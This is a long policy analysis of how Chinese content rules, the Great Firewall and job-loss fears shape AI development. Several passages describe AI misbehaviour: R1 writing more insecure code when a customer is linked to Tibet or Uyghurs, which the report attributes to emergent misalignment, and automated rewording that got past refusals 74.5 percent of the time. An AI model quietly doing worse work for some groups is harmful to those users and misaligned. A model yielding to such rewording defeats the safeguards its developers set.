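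CrowdStrike has the best evidence that political tuning can make a model worse at other work. It asked R1 to complete 50 coding tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts. R1's code had severe security flaws 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no sensitive phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

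That Tibet figure comes from only about 250 answers and is apparently the largest increase among the 121 combinations, so chance probably inflated it. The scores also came from an AI judge, which agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable in 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so the effect is probably real.

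CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in others. R1 may have learned negative associations with certain groups and then done worse work for them. CrowdStrike has no direct evidence of this, but it saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Meta did Llama's original training, so DeepSeek's filtering of its own pre-training data can't be the whole explanation.

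The effect on general ability is tiny. If one coding request in 1,000 mentioned Tibet, and the rate of vulnerable code for those requests were the full 8.2 percentage points higher, R1's overall rate would rise from 19 percent to about 19.01 percent. CrowdStrike found that R1 was a very capable programmer when prompts contained no such phrases.

Outsiders have reduced political refusals in published Chinese models with little loss of ability. This suggests that the refusals are largely separate from the models' reasoning. But retraining a finished model can't show how capable it would have been if it had been trained on different data from the start.

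### What users lose

Censorship sometimes makes chatbots less useful for ordinary tasks. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. Ernie sometimes ended a conversation over a forbidden prompt and deleted the earlier messages. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) asked DeepSeek about differing views of the events of June 1989, and it replied by praising the Party's development goals.

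Content rules seem to have a limited effect on non-political requests. Liu and colleagues included 12 such requests, and the Chinese models were 8 percentage points more likely to refuse when the task involved organising people. With four models and so few prompts, that is probably a difference of about two refusals.

Such failures hurt Chinese companies less at home than they would in an open market, because domestic competitors face the same rules and the government blocks the leading foreign chatbots. Foreign customers can choose American models, but many apparently don't mind the restrictions. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

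### A lasting handicap or a small fixed cost

People who see censorship as a lasting handicap expect it to worsen as models advance. A chatbot that only answers questions can refuse a few subjects, but an agent that reads websites, writes reports and runs software may encounter political material in any task. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) warned that censored training data could affect non-political products such as predictive text and article recommendations.

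Content rules would also become a greater burden if officials demanded censorship that was hard to evade. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and the reworded requests succeeded 74.5 percent of the time. If the CAC began testing models against equally determined users, developers would have to do far more work and would probably block more legitimate requests.

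The opposing argument is that complying with content rules doesn't take much more work as models improve, because a larger model doesn't need a longer list of forbidden subjects, and better models can write the test questions and filter the data themselves. In July 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concluded that China had found a "functional balance" between control and quality, with its best models close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

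The evidence since then mostly supports the view that the rules reduce capability only slightly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's June 2026 model level with an OpenAI model from December 2025, although Chinese companies had been working under the content rules for nearly three years. A reasonable guess is that the rules set a large lab back by between a week and a month each year, mostly by taking up staff time, and cause no loss in mathematics, science or ordinary coding that current tests can detect. This guess could be too low if data filtering does damage that nobody has measured.

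### An experiment that would settle it

A lab could train four versions of the same model from scratch, with the same design, chips and amount of data:

| | No political tuning | Political tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary data filters** | Version A | Version B |
| **Ordinary and political data filters** | Version C | Version D |

All four versions would keep the usual filters for pornography and spam. Comparing A with C would show how much political data filtering reduces capability, and comparing A with B would show how much political tuning does. Version D would show whether the two together do more harm than either alone. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the loss grows with model size.

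The tests would have to be much larger than the usual ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference *d* between two models that each answer a share *p* of questions correctly, a researcher needs roughly this many questions per model:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a difference of one percentage point at about 80 percent accuracy, *n* is about 25,000. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number. CAISI's Stanford mathematics test has 58 problems, so each problem is worth 1.7 points. Small changes in wording can shift a score by more than that. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommended. The lab would also have to train each version several times, because identical training runs can produce slightly different models.

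A small precedent for comparing training data is *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, which compared language tools trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia with tools trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version classified a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as positive, as a human did, while the Baidu version classified it as negative. But the two encyclopedias also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of censorship.

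Training four frontier models would be very expensive. Chinese labs could run the cheaper half of the experiment by tuning one model twice after its initial training, once with the political examples and once without. They may already have the results, since developers normally test a model before and after tuning it.

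## How information controls limit access to foreign data, models and tools

Besides regulating what companies put into their models and what their chatbots produce, China filters the internet for everyone in the country, including AI researchers. A lab in Hangzhou may therefore be unable to open the page for a foreign dataset, a new French model or an encyclopedia article.

### What the Great Firewall blocks

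China's Great Firewall inspects traffic crossing the country's border and cuts connections to forbidden sites. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) reports tests of 1.02 billion domains over 20 months. The firewall blocked about 943,000 of them over unencrypted connections and 55,000 over encrypted ones. Most of the blocked domains have nothing to do with AI, but the government has also blocked YouTube, Wikipedia and Google's search engine for years, and AI developers elsewhere rely on all three for research or training data.

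The Chinese government blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023, about three months after the chatbot's launch (Chiu, 2024). People in China had been using it for homework and to satirise pro-government figures. OpenAI didn't officially serve China, so they had reached it through copies of the site that local developers set up.

The block that matters most to AI labs is on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models and datasets. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* (L-Squared) reports that users in China had trouble reaching the site in May 2023 and that it has been unavailable without special access since at least 12 September that year. A company spokesperson blamed "government regulations" when asked by Matsakis (2023) for *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*. In June 2026,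 the internet censorship monitor Voidly (2026) still listed China among 16 countries whose networks block the site.

The government has never explained the decision. L-Squared suggests that officials objected to models that hadn't gone through the new filing process, and perhaps wanted developers to use Chinese platforms. *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*, published in the newsletter Interconnect, instead attributes the decision to the datasets, some of which contain statements about China that officials might dislike.

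Officials have been more lenient with GitHub, the American site where programmers share code. They have blocked it several times but always restored access. In 2013 the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee publicly criticised one of these blocks. L-Squared thinks GitHub's importance to Chinese programmers has protected it from a permanent ban. Hugging Face was also important to AI developers by 2023, but their complaints didn't restore access to it. One engineer in Beijing spent weeks contacting government offices, which kept referring him to one another. He told the national cybersecurity emergency centre that training models had become almost impossible.

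### How researchers get around it

L-Squared notes that most researchers at companies and universities can get past the firewall legally, because their employers tend to have permission to use virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry traffic through another country. Companies can also lease approved international lines. Individuals have less reliable connections and take more risk. The authorities had recently taken three years' salary from one programmer for using a VPN, according to L-Squared.

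A volunteer project called HF-Mirror offers users in China copies of Hugging Face's content. Chinese alternatives include Alibaba's ModelScope and Baidu's AI Studio, but they were poor substitutes when the block began. ModelScope had just over 1,000 models in July 2023, compared with more than 200,000 on Hugging Face. Companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site, and AI Studio required developers to use Baidu's own programming tools.

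Alternatives to Hugging Face have mattered less than they might have, because Chinese labs still use it. The European Open Source AI Index found that they publish most of their major models there. The government lets the country's best AI companies share their work with foreigners on the site, although ordinary Chinese students can't open it.

### Foreign models in Chinese products

A Chinese start-up building a chatbot on another developer's model has fewer options than a researcher. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that preceded the current content standard, required such a company to use a model already filed with regulators. This excluded the leading American models, because their developers hadn't filed them.

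The requirements in the 2025 standard no longer include this clause. But a product built on a filed model can use a simpler local registration, while one built on an unfiled model would apparently need the full process. Foreign companies still choose Chinese models. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, which completed filing in November 2025, runs on a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

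This restriction hardly affects frontier labs, which train their own models. It may even help them, since Chinese businesses that can't use GPT or Gemini have to buy from Chinese labs, and that revenue helps pay for the next training run. The restriction hurts those businesses by leaving them with weaker models, but less than it did in 2023, because Chinese models have improved so much.

China also restricts what data can leave the country. A company needs government approval to send "important data" abroad and has to meet conditions, such as signing a standard contract, before exporting large amounts of personal information. A lab that rented chips in Malaysia could train on public web pages there without much difficulty, but it couldn't freely send its Chinese users' conversations to the same data centre. These rules are more likely to interfere with the later stages of training, when developers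 use such conversations to improve a model's answers.

### Foreign text and the official alternative

Chinese developers need foreign data partly because the open web contains so little Chinese. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many labs use, is about 42 percent English and 4.2 percent Chinese, although those figures come from a ChatGPT answer. Censorship is one cause of the shortage, and another is that a lot of Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can't collect it.

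A lab that gave up foreign text would lose most of the world's published science and much computer code and documentation. The 2024 technical document nearly required this by banning companies from training public chatbots on any information the government blocks. Taken literally, the ban covered Wikipedia, and L-Squared thought the draft version would also rule out datasets from Hugging Face. But the same document allowed foreign data if developers "reasonably matched" it with domestic data. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the draft, describes the rules as requiring more foreign-language content. The current standard still allows foreign data and sets no fixed ratio of foreign to domestic data, and its requirements on data sources don't repeat the ban on blocked information.

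Chinese developers use large amounts of foreign data. In June 2025 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, released a training dataset of about 35 terabytes. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22.5 terabytes of it is English text from Nemotron-CC, a collection that the American chipmaker Nvidia filtered from Common Crawl. Chinese web pages make up 5.2 terabytes. An English crawl that large almost certainly contains pages from sites that China blocks.

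The state's answer to the shortage of Chinese text is much smaller. On 15 September 2026 the Cybersecurity Association of China released the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a collection of "trusted" text for training models, which it prepared under the CAC's guidance. The corpus holds 120 gigabytes, according to NetEase's *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), a reprint of a People's Daily report. Contributors include Baidu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and users must register and verify their identity to get the data, according to Sina's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026).

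The academy's Chinese web text alone is about 43 times larger. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 120 gigabytes is about 40 billion characters, or very roughly 27 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). That is less than a thousandth of the training data for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens. Earlier versions add a little more. ToolNavs' *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data* put version 2.0 at about 120 gigabytes too, and the 27 datasets then on the official platform at 2.7 terabytes in total.

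The official corpus can't replace foreign data, so labs probably use it for other reasons. Someone else has already screened its text, which saves labs work before filing. A developer could also repeat the text many times in training to strengthen the official account of a subject.

Some of the other state datasets could improve a model's abilities. Alongside Corpus 4.0, the CAC's partners released a cybersecurity dataset with examples of attacks, suspicious network traffic and software vulnerabilities. In July the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched AoCang, which draws on scientific data, research papers, patents and books, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences releases sci-tech corpus AoCang* (2026). Much of that material isn't on the open web, so AoCang might give Chinese labs data that American labs don't have. Xinhua didn't report the corpus's size.

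### OpenClaw

The government can also discourage people from using foreign AI tools that the firewall doesn't block. The main recent case is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that lets an AI model operate a computer, for example to send messages or manage files. It became so popular in China in early 2026 that people queued to have it installed on their laptops (Gordon 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*).

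In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* says some employees couldn't use it on their personal phones either. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued security guidelines and the central bank published its own warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

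The security concern was reasonable, and an American bank might ban OpenClaw for the same reason. An agent that can read someone's email and run commands is dangerous if an attacker takes control of it. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reported a warning from the national emergency response team that OpenClaw's default settings could expose users to cyberattacks.

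The state was also divided over whether to discourage OpenClaw. Local governments in major technology and manufacturing regions had been promoting it for a month, according to Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms*. The notices discouraging its use covered state workplaces, and private AI companies could still study the program, adapt it and sell models to its users. The notices slowed deployment in banks and ministries, but there is no sign that they slowed research on agents.

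### What foreign companies block

Chinese researchers also lose access to foreign AI because foreign companies refuse to serve them. The two kinds of block often overlap:

| Service | Does China block it? | Does the company bar users in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, since 2023 | No |
| GitHub | Occasionally | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |
| Claude | Unclear | Yes |

The entry for Claude is uncertain. Voidly's tests in April 2026 found that the firewall treated Claude's website differently from those of ChatGPT and Gemini, but there were only 12 to 14 tests. If Beijing took down the firewall, people in China could use Hugging Face again, but they would have official access to ChatGPT only if Beijing stopped blocking it and OpenAI lifted its ban.

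OpenAI's decision to block access from China mattered more to developers than the firewall did. Until 2024, they could use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets one program use another, even though China blocked the ChatGPT app. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* calls this a backdoor. OpenAI closed it on 9 July 2024, the date *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* had given in advance. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that the CAC and local authorities also punished several website operators in the first half of that year for offering access to ChatGPT.

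Neither side has succeeded completely. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes how start-ups and researchers in China keep finding ways to use Claude. Middlemen also resell access to foreign models, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* links this trade to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

The American effort in 2026 to stop distillation could hurt Chinese labs more than the firewall does, because a stronger model's answers are unusually good training data and labs can't get them from a mirror site. This constraint would remain even if the Party dropped all its information controls.

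Chinese rules don't forbid distillation, but a lab that follows them may end up with a record of every foreign model it has distilled. Under a training data standard that took effect in November 2025, developers should label AI-generated examples used in fine-tuning with the version of the model that produced them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

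### What the firewall costs a lab

For a large lab, the cost in time is probably small. Downloading the 22.5 terabytes of English text in the Beijing academy's dataset would take about this long:

| Connection speed | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 3 weeks |
| 10 megabits per second | 7 months |

A company with a fast international line can download foreign data once and then use it from its own servers without crossing the firewall again, but a student on a slow VPN can't realistically download it.

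Small delays could still add up. If blocked pages and dropped connections took up ten minutes of each researcher's eight-hour day, a lab would lose about 2 percent of its research time, or roughly one working week per person each year. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, and a lab with good international internet connections might lose almost nothing.

The evidence that the firewall lowers the quality of the best models is weaker. In 2023 the newsletter Interconnect argued that Chinese generative AI couldn't succeed without uninterrupted access to foreign open datasets. Chinese labs never lost that access, and they have since published some of the world's strongest open-weight models. Their models still trail American ones by some months, so the newsletter could still prove right, but the labs could hardly have stayed so close if the firewall had cut them off from foreign research.

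Students outside the leading universities, hobbyists and founders of small companies are the most likely to suffer. They can't test a new foreign model on the day it comes out, and some may give up or move abroad. China would then have fewer good AI researchers in ten years, a loss that today's benchmarks don't measure. But ModelScope and the mirrors give beginners much of what they need, and most future employees of DeepSeek or Moonshot probably attend universities with legal access.

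Researchers could measure the effect of the sudden block on Hugging Face in September 2023 by recording how long mainland Chinese teams took to publish their own adaptations of new foreign models before and after it. They could then compare those delays with those of teams in Hong Kong or South Korea, which have no such firewall. If the block mattered, the delay should have grown for mainland teams, especially small ones. But the United States tightened its chip export rules about five weeks later, and a shortage of chips would also have slowed mainland teams. Focusing on small adaptations that need only a few ordinary chips would reduce this problem.

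A company with staff on both sides of the firewall could get a clearer answer by giving its Beijing and Singapore offices the same research task and chips. If the Beijing team took longer, the company could give it an unfiltered connection and see whether the difference disappeared.

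## Fear of unemployment and limits on automation

Chinese officials began to worry seriously about AI's effect on jobs only around 2024, decades after they began censoring the internet. Since then the government has issued risk assessments, a well-publicised ruling against an employer, and a national policy on AI and employment.

### How the worry spread

Sheehan has twice run a survey in which about 12 influential people who inform Chinese AI regulation and company policy ranked a list of AI risks by how much each one worried them over the coming decade. The risk to jobs rose from sixth out of seven in early 2024 to second in early 2026, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other risks.

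Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific. The participants weren't a random sample, and their rankings may not reflect what they believe. Chance also affects the rankings in a group this small. If 12 people ranked seven risks at random, each risk's average position would typically be about 0.6 of a place from the middle, so risks that worried people about equally could easily swap places. Chance is less likely to explain the wide lead jobs had in 2026. Official documents also expressed more concern over the same period, which is better evidence than the surveys.

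Sheehan thinks China's leaders were relaxed about job losses from AI at first because of their experience with earlier layoffs. State-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, and most Chinese people still ended up far richer. Officials could reasonably have expected AI to follow the same pattern.

An essay in Asterisk describes mass layoffs in Tiexi, an industrial district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, where half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. The government set up centres to pay allowances and retrain people, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Many Chinese people concluded that nobody would help them if they fell behind. The essay argues that this is one reason they adopt new technology so eagerly, and that their fear can look like enthusiasm in polls. More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents in one poll thought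 AI did more good than harm, but people can believe that and still learn to use AI mainly to avoid losing their jobs.

The enormous layoffs of the 1990s are also a reason to doubt that the Party will always protect jobs, because it pushed them through when it thought the economy needed them. But export factories on the south coast were hiring millions of people at the time, and nobody knows whether AI will create jobs on that scale.

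### Wuhan's robotaxis

Several policy advisers separately told Sheehan that the turning point was a dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan. Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service there in 2024, under a brand name that means "Radish Run". In late June, a local taxi company published a letter complaining that its drivers' incomes were falling. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the part about robotaxis got the attention. The company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood.

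A couple of weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who wasn't badly hurt. People online disagreed about who was to blame, but the accident drew more attention to the letter, and robotaxis taking people's jobs became a top trending topic on Chinese social media. Even a Shanghai insurance worker who enjoyed a ride in Wuhan told Fortune (2024) that governments would have to worry if every taxi driver lost their job.

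Scanlon writes that the authorities then froze approvals for new Baidu robotaxis, and the company's expansion into more cities, for several months in the second half of 2024. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) dates the freeze to late 2024 and reports that regulators wanted to calm the public and began issuing permits again in early 2025.

What the drivers did is less clear. Bloomberg mentions protests by Wuhan residents. Someone told Sheehan that drivers had protested by repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system was paralysed. He searched for evidence and found none. Censors might have removed it, or the drivers' protest might never have happened. He finds the rumour somewhat credible because the official reaction seems too strong for a brief argument on social media, but that is weak evidence, since the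 Party often reacts strongly to online anger.

Regulators suspended new robotaxi permits again in April 2026, this time after an outage in Baidu's Wuhan service. The suspension was a safety measure, so it isn't evidence of concern about jobs. Regulators have since resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

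Similar interventions may have happened without becoming public. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the jobs of the company's millions of couriers. This is one person's account, but informal pressure of this kind would leave no written rule.

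### How bad unemployment is

Young people have the most trouble finding work. In August 2026, 18.9 percent of the urban workforce aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was unemployed (Cheng, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, 2026). By October the rate had fallen to 17.2 percent (钛媒体, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). It usually peaks in August, when new graduates start looking for work.

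Unemployment is much lower among older workers. In October, the rate was 3.9 percent for those aged 30 to 59, and the overall urban rate was 5.1 percent, below the government's target of around 5.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

These figures don't show that AI is causing unemployment. Youth unemployment was also 18.9 percent in August 2025, so the summer peak did not change during a year of rapid AI adoption. In mid-2023, before companies used much generative AI, it reached 21.3 percent under an older method that included students, and the government stopped publishing the figure for several months. Scanlon mentions other causes, including weak hiring by private companies and the property crisis.

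But people can blame AI for a bad job market whether or not it is responsible, and the Party worries about that too. Sheehan describes this as the Party worrying about public anxiety. State media have told technology companies not to exaggerate what their products can do, and online platforms to stop promoting the message that anyone who doesn't use AI will be left behind.

### The first measures

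The government first responded in AI Plus, the same August 2025 plan that set high targets for the use of AI devices and agents. The State Council told officials to strengthen assessments of the employment risks of AI applications and to direct "innovation resources" towards uses that create jobs. Sheehan expected little to come of the assessments. A couple of months later, however, a national standards group finalised guidance on carrying them out for generative AI. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese regulators often start with loose rules and tighten them later. They first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021, barely enforced the rule, then spent four years making it more precise.

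Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety and Governance Framework, released in September 2025, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy. The previous year's version had mentioned only that AI was changing industries and "traditional views on employment". The new passage does not require employers to do anything about the decline.

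In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised a case in which a technology company had eliminated an employee's job because AI could do the work. Chinese law lets a company end a contract after a major change in the circumstances in which it was signed, and the company argued that the arrival of AI was such a change. The arbitrator disagreed, because the change has to be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, like a natural disaster, and this company had chosen to adopt AI. It had to pay the employee 791,815 yuan ($113,956), according to *China on AI Job Loss*, a ChinaTalk article by Stephen G. The bureau added that employers should first consider changing the worker's contract, retraining the worker or offering another job.

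Scanlon calls the decision a court ruling and compares its status as a "model case" to binding precedent in American law. Stephen G. and Sheehan both call it an arbitration. A Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. said it would guide similar cases locally and might influence other provinces, which is much weaker than binding precedent. But the principle seems to be spreading. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in April 2026 that courts had also ruled that companies can't fire workers simply to replace them with AI.

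The rulings make automation more expensive but do not forbid it. A company that saved 400,000 yuan a year by automating a job would recover the compensation in about two years. It could also avoid this compensation by not replacing people who leave, or by hiring on short contracts. Many workers never go to arbitration, partly because they fear future employers would hold it against them.

### The October 2026 guidelines

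The labour ministry promised in January 2026 to issue policy on AI and employment. In June the government's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 made avoiding large-scale unemployment the "bottom line". On 23 October the General Office of the State Council published the main policy, a set of guidelines with 18 tasks in six areas, as described in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

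China's guidelines on AI and jobs come closest to limiting automation in their passage on labour-intensive industries. Officials should carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in these industries, in Yicai Global's translation (*China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026), and keep the impact on workers as small as possible. They should give priority to AI in dangerous jobs and in jobs that employers struggle to fill.

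Some of the tasks are instructions to officials, while others only encourage companies to act:

| Measure | Addressed to | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing AI projects that could cause heavy job losses, in fields where market entry is regulated | Officials | Instruction |
| Assess job risks of AI projects in other fields | Officials | Instruction, but adapted to local conditions |
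| Manage the use of AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials | Instruction, with no numerical limits |
| Prepare emergency plans for job losses caused by AI | Officials | Instruction |
| Pay unemployment insurance in full and on time to those who qualify | Officials | Instruction to apply existing rules |
| Warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale, and help them change jobs | Companies | Encouragement |

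Zhang and Fan (2026) draw the same distinction in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, writing that the plan directs officials to assess risks and urges companies to give notice. Even the plan's firmest instruction leaves officials free to approve a project. A city considering a large robotaxi service, for instance, might have to estimate how many drivers would lose work and arrange help for them, but it could still approve the service.

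The full text of the guidelines contains no penalties for companies, no list of labour-intensive industries and no budget. It also omits the toughest ideas in the Chinese debate. At the 2025 annual session of China's legislature, Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation pointed to foreign practices that China could copy, such as forbidding a company to replace more than 30 percent of the workers in one type of job, or taxing automation to pay for unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng, who runs iFlytek, proposed a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The guidelines include a similar "unemployment buffer period", but they only encourage companies to try it and let them choose how long it lasts.

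Much of the document promotes AI. It tells local governments to carry out AI Plus, make AI cheaper for small businesses, and use state investment funds to support AI companies. Officials can cite it as easily to justify automating as to justify waiting.

Vague instructions can still influence local leaders, because they know that officials can be punished for unrest in their areas. A mayor who has heard from Beijing that mass unemployment is unacceptable may refuse a project that the guidelines would allow. The guidelines are only six weeks old, so it is too early to know how officials will use them.

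### Who would support the unemployed

Governments can let companies automate faster if people who lose their jobs still have enough to live on. China's leaders disagree with some of the country's best-known economists about how much support to provide.

Xi has argued against generous welfare for years. In a 2021 speech he criticised Latin American governments whose spending had, in his view, created "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". In 2022 he warned in the Party journal Seeking Truth against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Part of his objection is that governments promise more than they can afford, and this objection might weaken if AI made China much richer. But Sheehan suspects Xi also dislikes welfare on principle.

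Cai Fang, probably China's most famous labour economist, argued in February 2026 that AI would soon equal or surpass human intelligence and increasingly replace human jobs. He called for higher social spending and for the government to explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He also proposed subsidising jobs where productivity hardly rises, such as performing arts, and businesses that people value for nostalgic reasons, such as bookshops. Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* also recommends reforming household registration, the system that ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. Without reform, a migrant worker who lost a job to AI might not qualify for help in the city where the job was.

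Cai only advises the government, so Scanlon goes too far in concluding from these proposals that Chinese officials now expect AI to require a fundamental change in employment policy. The October guidelines include a promise of better insurance for gig workers, but nothing like a basic income. Cai has also sounded less certain recently, telling a conference in Shanghai that AI's effect on employment was highly uncertain and that the government should prepare before it is felt.

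Supporting displaced workers would also be expensive. Between 2016 and 2020, the central government set aside 100 billion yuan to support about 1.3 million coal workers who had lost their jobs, or roughly 77,000 yuan each. At the same rate, supporting 10 million workers replaced by AI would cost 770 billion yuan. Local governments had to contribute similar sums for the coal workers, and many local governments are now deep in debt and paying their own staff late. A basic income of just 1,000 yuan a month for 1.4 billion people would cost far more, at 16.8 trillion yuan a year.

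If Xi keeps China from building a welfare state, the Party will have to rely more on keeping people in their jobs. Companies would then bear more of the cost of automation, and officials would have a stronger reason to slow it down. A welfare state could therefore help China adopt AI faster, but Xi opposes one for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### How much this slows automation

Scanlon argues that Americans overestimate how easily China can spread AI through its economy because they overlook the Party's fear of collective action. She concludes that China may be structurally less capable of disruptive AI adoption than many people think.

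Wuhan is her best evidence. The Party gave way to an online outcry over a technology it was eager to promote, even though few drivers had yet lost their jobs to robotaxis. This also counts against the view that Beijing is confident enough of containing unrest to let companies automate freely. But the freeze lasted only months, and Baidu's business survived. A government that makes concessions when people are angry and withdraws them when they calm down will slow adoption only temporarily.

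The opposing argument is that China needs automation for political reasons as much as economic ones, and that refusing to automate is more dangerous than automating. On this view, as the workforce shrinks, fewer workers will have to support more pensioners, and the Party's performance legitimacy will suffer unless output per worker rises quickly enough. Other official policies seem to reflect this view. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which the CAC's Party office also issued, explains in unusual detail how factories should use large models and AI agents. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua.

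An ageing workforce makes it easier to automate some jobs, because a factory can replace people with machines as they retire. But this helps only if AI eliminates jobs slowly and where workers are scarce. If the workforce shrank by 1 percent a year while AI eliminated 3 percent of jobs, retirement would absorb only a third of the losses. Many of the shortages are also in jobs that don't suit the young people now looking for work. A chatbot that replaces junior office staff doesn't help a factory that can't find welders, and it makes it harder for new graduates to find work. Under the October guidelines, AI is meant to go first to places that lack workers, but language models are currently much better at office work than at welding.

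In some industries, low wages probably hold automation back more than politics does. A Chinese clothing manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that his automated production line was idle because it was too expensive to start up, and that his experienced workers made better clothes anyway. Removing every rule on AI and jobs wouldn't change his decision. Such rules are more likely to limit automation where it is already cheap and the workers are numerous and visible, as with taxi drivers and couriers.

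### Whether it reaches the labs

None of these measures limits the training of models. The risk assessments apply to particular uses of AI, the rulings concern dismissals, and the Wuhan freeze kept cars off the road. A lab could train a model capable of doing most office work without having to assess its effect on employment. Officials might later stop a bank from using it to replace 10,000 clerks, but the model would already exist.

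Warnings about much greater job losses haven't changed this so far either. In November 2025 a DeepSeek representative told the government-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that the AI revolution would have succeeded when it had replaced the vast majority of human jobs. He urged AI companies to warn the public which jobs would disappear first. The guidelines issued 11 months later put no new restrictions on companies with that ambition. If fear of mass unemployment were keeping the Party out of an AGI race, that would have been a natural time to show it. But officials may not have believed him, in which case they could still react when the losses look closer.

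The instruction to direct "innovation resources" towards job creation comes closest to affecting research. The State Council included it in AI Plus and repeated it in the October guidelines. Officials could use it to move grants and cheap computing power from general models to tools that help workers do their existing jobs. Sheehan doubts this will achieve much, because companies earn more by replacing workers and the leading labs depend mostly on private money.

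In a 2025 paper on AI and employment, Cai argues that laws and policies should make developers put employment first throughout development, and that developers shouldn't aim to replace workers. Such a rule could cover AI labs, but it would be hard to apply to a general model. The same model can help an accountant work faster or let her employer dismiss her, and nobody can tell from the training run which will happen.

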